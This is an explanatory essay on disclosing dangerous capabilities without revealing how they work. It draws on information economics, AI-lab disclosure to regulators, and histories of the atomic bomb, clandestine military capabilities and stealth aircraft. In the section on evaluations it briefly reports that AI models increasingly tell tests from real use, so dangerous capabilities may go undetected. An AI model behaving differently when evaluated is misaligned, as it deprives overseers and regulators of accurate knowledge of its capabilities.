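# How to disclose a dangerous capability when the details cannot be shared

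## Why a warning about a dangerous capability is hard to prove

Partial disclosure means announcing that a dangerous capability exists while withholding how it works. Governments have done this with weapons such as the atomic bomb, scientists and software engineers have done it with discoveries that others could misuse, and AI companies now do it with their models. The discloser usually wants someone to act on the news, for example a rival to hold back or a regulator to write rules. Whether they act depends largely on whether they believe the warning.

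A capability claim is a statement that someone can do a specified dangerous thing, or has a system that can. Making one takes almost no effort, so a careful recipient will want verifiable detail, meaning information that lets them check the claim without trusting the person who makes it. But the detail needed to prove the claim is often enough to give others the capability. A chemist who claims to have found an easy route to a new nerve agent could safely publish a photograph of a flask, but it would prove nothing. Publishing the route would prove the claim, but it would also give the route to every reader.

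### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a milder form of this difficulty, which arises in the sale of inventions, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose an inventor knows a cheaper way to refine a metal. If the inventor explains the method to a manufacturer, the manufacturer can use it without paying. If the inventor refuses to explain, the manufacturer has only the inventor's promise that it works.

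Arrow saw two partial remedies. Property rights, such as patents, let an inventor explain first and charge afterwards. Without such rights, a buyer can judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. A patent won't stop a hostile state or a criminal from using a dangerous capability, so only the second remedy is left. Recipients do tend to judge a warning by how earlier warnings of its kind turned out. This works poorly for unprecedented dangers, because a true warning about one gets only as much credence as the average warning has earned.

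The stakes differ too. Arrow's inventor loses a payment, whereas someone who reveals a dangerous method loses control of it, probably for good.

Even a bare announcement reveals useful information. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, without knowing how the tests were done. Knowledge that something can be done is called proof of feasibility. It helps others do it even without the method, because they know that the search is worth funding and roughly where to look.

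### Who hears the warning

How much harm a disclosure does depends on who receives it. Rivals are the most able to turn details into a working copy, and they may respond even to a claim without details. Companies use their most capable AI models internally, often for AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of computing power towards this use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own internal use.

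A regulator can use the same information to demand safeguards or prepare for a release. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require companies to report AI capabilities. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. But regulators also need a way to tell a sound warning from an empty one, because they face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

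The public can press for action and hold a developer to its earlier statements, but whatever the public learns, rivals and attackers learn too. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving the public summaries and giving fuller details to regulators and to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. An outsider who sees the secret evidence and reports a conclusion to people who are not allowed to see it is called a trusted intermediary.

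This helps, though the public must now trust the intermediary, and one more party knows the secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the trade-off for outside testers of AI models. Knowing what a model's training data contains helps testers infer which dangerous things the model may have learned, but it could also help competitors copy the developer's methods, and attackers could exploit it if it leaked.

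### What an announcement is worth

A bare claim to hold a dangerous capability is weak evidence if developers without the capability might also make it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer holds a dangerous capability, and the developer then announces that it does. If every developer with the capability would make this announcement, but so would half of those without it, perhaps to impress investors, then the announcement should raise the regulator's estimate to only about 18%.

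Suppose 1,000 developers are in this position. All 100 that have the capability announce it, and so do 450 of the 900 that don't. Of the 550 announcements, 100 are true, so the regulator should put the probability that any one of them is true at about 18%.

Suppose a test replaces the announcement, and every holder passes it but only 1 in 100 non-holders would. The 100 holders pass, along with 9 of the 900 others. Since 100 of the 109 passes are genuine, the probability that someone who passes is a holder rises to about 92%.

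The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a holder produces it ÷ chance that a non-holder produces it)

The regulator starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the announcer has the capability. The announcement multiplies those odds by 2, and the test multiplies them by 100. Evidence affects the odds only through its multiplier, so making an announcement longer or more alarming doesn't help unless that makes it harder for someone without the capability to produce.

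To be believed, a discloser needs to show something that someone without the capability could almost never produce. More convincing evidence also tends to give readers more help in building the capability, because what only a holder can produce is usually part of the know-how. But evidence can be convincing without giving that help. A hash commitment, which is a short published fingerprint of a secret document, can later prove that the document existed and that nobody has changed it. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

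### Cheap talk

In the example, the announcement was weak because half of those without the capability would have made it too. How many would do so in practice depends on what they stand to gain. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, whom an employer can place in a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing by asking.

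Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker with a moderate reason to mislead can still communicate, but only coarsely. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from MIT, gives a version with simple numbers. Applied to a developer, it runs as follows:

1. The developer's capability is a number between 0 and 1. The developer knows it, and the listener considers every value equally likely.
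2. The listener wants an accurate estimate. The developer wants the estimate to come out too high by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from the estimate it wants.
3. Precise claims fail. If the listener believed exact figures, the developer would add *b* to the true one.
4. A choice between "low" and "high" can survive, with the boundary at ½ − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. On hearing "low" the listener estimates 0.15, and on hearing "high", 0.65.
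5. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the listener to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so it gains nothing by switching words. Developers below 0.3 prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high". Nobody has a reason to lie.

As *b* grows, the boundary moves down and "high" covers more of the range. At *b* = ¼ the boundary reaches zero, and the listener can learn nothing from words alone. Wolitzky also notes that talk is useless when whatever one side gains the other loses. Hostile states' interests are rarely that opposed, since both would normally prefer to avoid a war that neither intends. But an ally can learn much more from an unsupported warning than an enemy can.

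### When silence gives the answer, and when it does not

The result changes if the listener can check every statement, so that the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says only that a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with apples in the box therefore discloses how many there are, a result economists call unravelling.

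Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman tries to persuade a buyer or a regulated firm tries to persuade a regulator. The listener adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the speaker withholds is very unfavourable, so the speaker's best reply is to disclose everything.

This argument assumes that proof is free. If it were free for dangerous capabilities, regulators could simply wait and treat silence as a confession. But suppose, in the apple example, that every number of apples is equally likely and that opening a box for inspection costs the seller 20 apples. A seller with 30 would net only 10 by opening the box. The market settles where sellers with fewer than 40 stay silent and buyers pay 20 for a closed box, the average of what such boxes hold. Silence is still mildly bad news, but buyers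 can no longer tell an empty box from one with 39 apples.

Grossman set aside a case that is closer to the present problem. A doctor who has made real contributions to the study of ulcers might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain them. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the patient cannot easily check that. Proving the claim would mean teaching the skill. That is merely slow for a doctor, but teaching someone to make a weapon is itself harmful, and the harm grows with the danger of the capability. The holders of the worst weapons may therefore have the best reason to stay quiet, whereas sellers in the apple market open their fullest boxes.

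Unravelling also requires the listener to know when the speaker is holding something back. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". AI regulators are far from being able to do this. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot independently find out which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. In some cases they cannot demand this information until they establish that the law covers the company, and they need the same information to establish that.

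Real disclosures fall between these two bodies of theory, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the extremes of a continuum. The recipient can usually check some of the discloser's claims, and lying usually has some downside for the discloser.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

Sceptical listeners also interpret a company's silence differently, depending on what they would consider bad news. An investor who hopes the company's model is powerful takes silence to mean that the company has little to show, while a regulator who worries that the model is powerful concludes that the company is hiding something.

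The speaker may be tempted either to overstate or to understate a capability. A company raising money gains from seeming more capable than it is, and so does a state that wants to deter an attack. But the company would rather seem harmless to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that admitting how little human oversight a company's internal models receive could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. A recipient who knows only that the speaker is self-interested can't tell whether to adjust the claim up or down.

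A public statement can sometimes be credible when the speaker is tempted to lie in opposite directions to two audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a firm that always wants a high credit rating from its lenders and low wage demands from its union. Neither would believe the firm in private. In public, any lie that helps the firm with one group hurts it with the other, so both may believe what it says.

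The same reasoning applies to an AI company that speaks to investors and a regulator at once. Give the company some invented payoffs for telling the truth instead of lying:

| The company's true position | With investors | With the regulator | In public |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the capability | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| It does not | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The company would lie in private, to investors if it lacked the capability and to the regulator if it had it, but in public it does better by telling the truth in both cases. This result depends on the size of the payoffs. If a capable company lost 4 instead of 1 by being honest with the regulator, its total payoff from telling the truth in public would fall to −1, and the announcement would again be worthless.

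*Lobbying with two audiences* extends the model to statements that the speaker can back with checkable evidence, and finds that this kind of mutual discipline disappears. In some cases, the speaker would prove everything to each audience separately but not to both together. This is one argument for confidential briefings, apart from the risk that a secret will leak.

### Model weights and evaluations

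Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, can also modify or adapt it. Giving a sceptic the weights would therefore be excellent proof of what the model can do, but it would also give them the whole capability.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The result depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do through prompting, tools or further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour testers find as only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that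 when a developer publishes the weights, assessors should consider what a well-resourced group could extract through further training, which may be far more than the released model shows.

This makes evaluations better at confirming a capability than at ruling one out. In the example of 1,000 developers, if weak elicitation lets the test detect only 70 of the 100 holders, the other 30 fail alongside 891 non-holders. A developer that fails the test therefore still has about a 3% chance of holding the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

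Publishing the test in full would make the result easier to check, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A prompt that produces a weapon design for a tester will also produce it for anyone else with access to the model.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions apply to each case of partial disclosure, from the atomic bomb to the AI disclosures of 2026:

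1. What did the discloser say? A vague claim gives less away, but it is also harder to prove wrong.
2. What did the discloser withhold, and from whom? Regulators or outside experts may have seen what the public did not.
3. What could the recipient check without trusting the discloser? In the worked example, this was the difference between 18% and 92%.
4. How long did the secret last? Others may steal the method or, once they know it is possible, find it for themselves.
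5. Did the claim hold up? The answer affects how readily people will believe the next warning of the same kind.

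## What the United States told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union were allies when American scientists built the atomic bomb, but the Americans kept it secret from the Soviets. President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin about it in a brief remark in July 1945, though Soviet spies had been reporting on the work for years. Two weeks after Truman's remark, an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, and within another week the US government published a general account of how its scientists had made the bomb. Scientists had been arguing about how much to disclose since before the bomb project existed.

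### The attempt to stop publication on fission

At the end of 1938, scientists discovered fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom and releases energy. If each split also released more than one neutron, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on them. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed what happened next from the physicists' letters and cables.

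On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris, and said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. They had not agreed, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had responded to the idea with "Nuts!". No cable came, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and they agreed to hold their papers back after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, though Fermi did so reluctantly.

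Szilard's circle then offered the French a fairly practical scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the scheme. Joliot refused, and he had decent reasons. He doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and if others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Copies passed around four countries would probably leak. The secret also seemed to be out, because an American press release had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already found what his own group had just published.

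On 22 April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and war office. Weart thinks the estimate may also have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. It was enough to start government research programmes, though nobody could have built a bomb from it.

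American physicists did manage to censor themselves a year later. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired, which withheld the sensitive ones and passed them privately to a few researchers. By then Columbia had kept back a measurement by Fermi and a student showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon was the most practical candidate. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the Columbia result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

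### What Flyorov inferred from the silence

The censorship also drew the attention of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, who noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

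Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the silence because he knew the field well. He had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and he could tell that an active subject should have been producing papers. His inference was not conclusive, since physicists who had left for radar work would also have stopped publishing. Still, specialists are the most likely to notice such a gap and the best able to act on it. To hide the gap, the censors would have had to keep plausible, harmless papers coming out.

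Flyorov's letter may have helped bring about the Soviet bomb programme, but it probably did little on its own, because Stalin had other sources. The International Churchill Society (2013) dates his knowledge of British bomb research to September 1941. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that until then the Soviets had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and that reports from spies changed this. A small Soviet programme followed in late 1942 and early 1943.

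### Bohr's proposal to tell Moscow early

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, learned of the Anglo-American project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. He soon decided that Britain and the United States should raise the subject with Stalin before the bomb was finished. Bohr (1950), in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, quotes the memorandum he gave President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944. Its argument runs roughly like this:

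1. Any lead in atomic weapons will be temporary, while an arms race would be a permanent danger.
2. Preventing a race that each side prepares in secret would take openness about industry and military preparations, which no state will concede unless it gets a guarantee of its own security in return.
3. Governments can find out whether the others are sincere only by asking what each would concede.
4. The best time to ask is while they are still fighting on the same side.

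In a second memorandum, in March 1945, Bohr explained how little the first approach had to contain. The governments needed only to discuss what each would do if the prospects of atomic physics came true, and those prospects were already common knowledge "in outline". He warned that if the Americans waited until the weapon was well advanced, the same approach might look like an attempt at coercion.

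This partial disclosure included almost no verifiable detail, but Bohr's purpose hardly required any. He wanted to find out Stalin's attitude to control, and he could do that without convincing Stalin that the bomb would work. The weakness of Bohr's plan was that a promise to cooperate on control would have meant little until inspectors could visit factories, and the plan depended on the Soviets eventually letting them in.

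Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, turned the idea down at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which used the British code name for the project, they rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about it and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. But Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin first, and to tell the public only after they had reached some understanding. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, pointed out in lectures later printed in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had not proposed telling the world.

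Secrecy was already failing against the Soviets. The International Churchill Society says that Roosevelt had known since at least September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated the project. On 29 September 1944, within two weeks of the Hyde Park meeting, the physicist Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, about the programme's weak support. On 2 October, Merkulov (1944) assured Beria in *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)* that his agents were still gathering details of uranium work abroad.

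### The case for a demonstration

By June 1945 the bomb was nearly ready, and a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory considered how the world should learn of it. The committee's paper, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up under an agreement with proper controls. The paper argued that if the United States instead destroyed a city without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American offer to abolish the weapon.

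A demonstration would have been strong evidence, because witnesses could see the explosion without learning how the bomb worked, and a country without a bomb could not fake one. But it would also have revealed to every government that a bomb was possible. Franck and colleagues wrote that even a demonstration might be a mistake if a control agreement looked unlikely. They thought it would be better to let other countries enter the arms race reluctantly, through "guesswork", without definite knowledge that the "thing does work". They expected the race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

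The main objection at the time was about Japan. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told the officials advising Truman on the bomb that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. The panel and the Chicago scientists were to some extent answering different questions. The panel was asked how to use the weapon in a war that was still killing Americans, whereas the Chicago scientists cared most about a future agreement between the great powers.

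At a meeting on 31 May, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test in New Mexico, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. This would have given Moscow proof of the bomb without making it public, but nobody pursued the idea.

A censor redacted the Franck Report before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the printed version with the original. The censor had changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand", which Wellerstein thinks was probably because the larger figure hinted at a hydrogen bomb. Other cuts protected no technical secret, including the removal of a statement that the way the weapon first became known could be of "fateful importance".

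### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Compton and colleagues recommended that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about its progress on the atomic bomb before using it, and invite their suggestions on how to cooperate. According to the Department of Energy history, the Interim Committee scaled this back so that Truman would only mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan. Truman and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, also agreed to stall if Stalin asked about it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

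Stimson and Churchill again discussed what to tell the Soviet Union on 22 July, six days after the successful test. Stimson's diary, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note* on the meeting, records that all present favoured telling the Russians at least that the work was under way and that the United States meant to use the bomb. Churchill had started to see the bomb as a useful argument in negotiations, which is close to what Bohr had feared.

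Truman spoke to Stalin two days later, after the afternoon session. No official record of the conversation survives. A separate State Department *Editor’s Note* collects what four people later wrote about it:

| Memoir | What Truman told Stalin | How Stalin responded |
|---|---|---|
| Truman | The United States had "a new weapon of unusual destructive force" | He was glad, and hoped for "good use of it against the Japanese" |
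| James Byrnes, Secretary of State | It had a new bomb far more destructive than any other, and would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered | He was glad, and hoped the Americans would use it |
| Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff | It had a weapon more powerful than any yet seen in war | He showed no special interest |
| Churchill, who stood about five yards away | Churchill could not hear it | He seemed delighted; Truman said he "never asked a question" |

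Truman does not use the word "atomic", describe the test or mention international control in any of these accounts. Oppenheimer later called this "carrying casualness rather far". He thought the participants mainly wanted to avoid the worst accusations of double-dealing, which is consistent with the brevity of Truman's remark.

Truman came away mistakenly believing that Stalin had not understood. He wrote on the back of a photograph that Stalin "did not know what I was talking about" (Truman Library, 1945). According to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*, Stalin had known about the project three years before Truman did.

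Truman thought he was giving a vague hint to someone who knew nothing about the bomb. Stalin could check the claim against reports from his own agents, so he had little reason to doubt it and could see how much Truman was leaving out. He learned little from the remark except that his American allies were willing to use the bomb soon and still did not want to discuss it with him.

### The Smyth Report

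On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Officials had planned it for more than a year. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the science, told Stimson in September 1944 that a detailed public account would be essential once the weapon had been used, according to another Department of Energy history. The people responsible for secrecy also wanted an official account, because too many workers knew too much for complete silence to last, and a published text would show them exactly how much they could disclose. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that the idea had support both from people who wanted to release as much as possible and from people who wanted to release as little as possible.

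Smyth and Richard Tolman, the scientific adviser who checked the text, drew up rules for what could go in. *Security Classification of Information* gives their tests in three groups:

1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from what they knew together with the knowledge that the project had succeeded.
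3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory in about a year.

The second group covers information that followed from proof that a bomb could work. Once Hiroshima had provided that proof, scientists elsewhere could rule out many doubts for themselves, so the censors saw little point in guarding such information.

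The published Smyth Report contained mostly nuclear physics. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces how the attempts to solve the bomb's design problems disappeared from the drafts, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The report entirely omits implosion, the method by which the Nagasaki bomb squeezed plutonium with explosives. It has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the site in Washington state where reactors produced the plutonium, although Hanford took up a fifth of the project's resources.

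Critics, Szilard among them, said the report gave away too much. Even a broad outline can save a rival a lot of time by showing which methods of making bomb material worked and which problems are worth attacking. Soviet officials thought the report valuable enough to have it translated and published quickly. The first edition said that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which the by-products of fission absorb neutrons, had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Someone deleted that statement from the later Princeton edition. In 1948, the American physicist Arnold Kramish found that the Russian translation followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence. A Soviet reader had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion can only have drawn attention to the problem.

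Smyth replied to the critics in 1962 that the report was not a blueprint. He listed major secrets it had kept, including the barriers used to separate uranium and the neutron absorption by xenon that had nearly shut down Hanford. (The first edition had revealed the problem, but not that xenon caused it.) The physicist von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, adds that foreign scientists found the report useful for learning but had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviets got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Von Hippel was answering the opposite complaint, made in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, that the report misled readers by emphasizing physics when engineering was the harder part. The report's omissions did give a lopsided picture, but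 von Hippel is right that its contents were accurate.

### Was the main secret that the bomb worked?

Smyth wrote that Hiroshima was "the great disclosure" because it showed that "an atomic bomb could be made." The basic principles were already public in 1940, and he thought that knowing them and being certain of success helped other countries much more than spies or publications did. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since he wrote the US government's published report on the bomb.

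The Soviet record offers a better test, because Stalin knew about the American project for years before he knew that it had succeeded. During that time he funded only a small programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, his government put the work under a special committee led by Beria and gave it the highest priority. A working bomb had prompted the crash programme that intelligence about a large foreign effort had not, as one would expect if proof of feasibility had been missing. But Germany's defeat had also freed money and people, and the bombing showed that the United States would use the weapon, so the effect of that proof can't be cleanly isolated.

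Details still mattered a good deal for the speed of the work. The carbon measurement is the clearest example, because German scientists believed a reactor was possible and still took the wrong route. The Soviets had their own bomb designs, but von Hippel notes that they tested a copy of the American one first because the designers feared execution if the first test failed. That test took place on 29 August 1949, within the range that Franck and colleagues had given. Historians cannot say how much later it would have happened without the spies. The claim is therefore a good explanation of why Stalin committed to building a bomb, but a much weaker one of how he got it so quickly.

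### Stimson's memorandum and the chance of a different outcome

On 25 April 1945, Stimson told Truman that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, would become "a primary question of our foreign relations" (Stimson, 1945, *Memo of Discussion with Truman*). At Potsdam he lost confidence in an approach to the Soviets, but by September he favored one again.

On 11 September 1945, shortly before he retired, Stimson sent Truman a memorandum proposing a direct offer to Moscow, after consultation with the British. The United States would stop improving and making bombs, and would lock away those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same and never to use one unless all three governments consented. The three would also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. Stimson warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet suspicion.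 He cared less about whether the Soviets learned to make a bomb in four years or in twenty than about whether they would be willing partners by then. He also advised against starting with a large international conference, which he thought the Soviets would not take seriously. Truman's cabinet divided over the proposal on 21 September, and Truman eventually took the issue to the United Nations, where the American plan for international control failed.

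There is little evidence that a franker approach would have prevented the arms race. Stalin had started his programme before Bohr wrote his first memorandum, and he already knew much of what more technical detail would have told him. When Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945, he worried that the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb, but Oppenheimer recalled that they were much less eager to discuss the subject than Byrnes was. In a conversation recorded by the State Department in 1946, Oppenheimer judged the proposed system of control "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system as it stood. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that events could have gone very differently while Stalin was in charge.

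These points do not fully refute Bohr's argument, which was more about trust and timing than technical information. An offer in 1944 would have come from an ally that did not yet have a bomb, whereas Stimson's would have come just after the United States had destroyed two cities. Stalin would have had good reason to see Stimson's offer as the kind of pressure Bohr had warned about.

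## Secret weapons and secret intelligence that governments chose to reveal

Truman's remark to Stalin at Potsdam did not weaken the atomic bomb, which is just as destructive when an enemy knows it exists. Other secrets can become less useful once revealed. A navy that tracks its rival's submarines by their noise may lose track of them once the rival finds out and builds quieter ones. Secret intelligence has the same weakness, because officials who learn that their telephones are tapped will stop using them.

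### When it pays to reveal a secret weapon

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call a military capability clandestine if it depends on secrecy to work, usually because it exploits a weakness that the adversary could repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) explains why such a capability is hard to use as a threat. It can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, but the adversary will probably disbelieve a bare claim, and a demonstration may show the adversary what to repair. Keeping the capability secret is also dangerous, because both sides may overrate their chances in a war when neither knows what the other has.

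Most scholars had concluded that states would hide secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2019) argue that revealing them can be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry, because it can have lasting effects on what the other side builds and spends money on. In a war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability might make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later.

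Within such a rivalry, they expect the choice to depend on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how well the adversary could respond. CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems. It would have been hard to replace, and the Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept quiet about it. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This revealed that the Americans could listen in, but they had other ways of doing so, and changing codes and procedures across the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow and expensive.

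Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was good at tracking them. Officials guarded this secret closely because they thought tracking gave them a warning of war that they could get in few other ways, and they expected the Soviets to counter it easily once they knew. A spy ring led by John Walker, who served in the US Navy, revealed the secret to the Soviets. They then built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them.

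By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the lost ability, and this time admirals discussed it openly, including in testimony to Congress. Long says in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that the Americans had become confident the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about the threat. A former policymaker told the researchers that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American industrial and military power and convince them it was too high to climb.

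The contrast between the two periods fits the theory well, but it comes from a single rivalry, and parts of it have other explanations. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy act on a longstanding preference for defence, so it might have kept its submarines near home even without Walker's help. American intentions were also not very secret. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on these submarines. An adversary may also copy a capability instead of countering it, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence*.

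A state can sometimes disclose a weapon only in part. Holmes suggests revealing what the weapon can do, such as hit a ship from a certain distance, while concealing the technical data an enemy would need to defeat it. Partial disclosure leaves room for bluffing. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae crowded onto their decks, impressed observers more than American ships that carried better missiles inside their hulls.

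### The announcement of stealth aircraft

In 1980 the US government revealed that it had developed stealth, a set of techniques that make an aircraft very hard to detect by radar. On 22 August Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in a *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) that the United States could now build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept. William Perry, the under secretary in charge of research, added that several test vehicles had flown. He said stealth combined many techniques and worked fully only in new designs. Perry then listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, the features of particular aircraft, and the budgets and schedules. Brown also refused to name the contractors, because that would show outsiders where to look.

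None of this let the Soviets check the central claim, but they had some independent evidence because the American trade press had reported on the research since 1975. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) notes that these reports covered the contract for the first test aircraft and its early flights in little detail.

Brown said that press leaks had left him little choice. A denial would not have been credible, and he thought a "no comment" would confirm the story without limiting further leaks. He hoped that admitting the programme existed would create a "firebreak" around the technical details. But it was also an election year, and President Jimmy Carter's opponent, Ronald Reagan, was attacking him as soft on defence for cancelling the B-1 bomber in 1977. News of a far better aircraft gave Carter a convenient reply.

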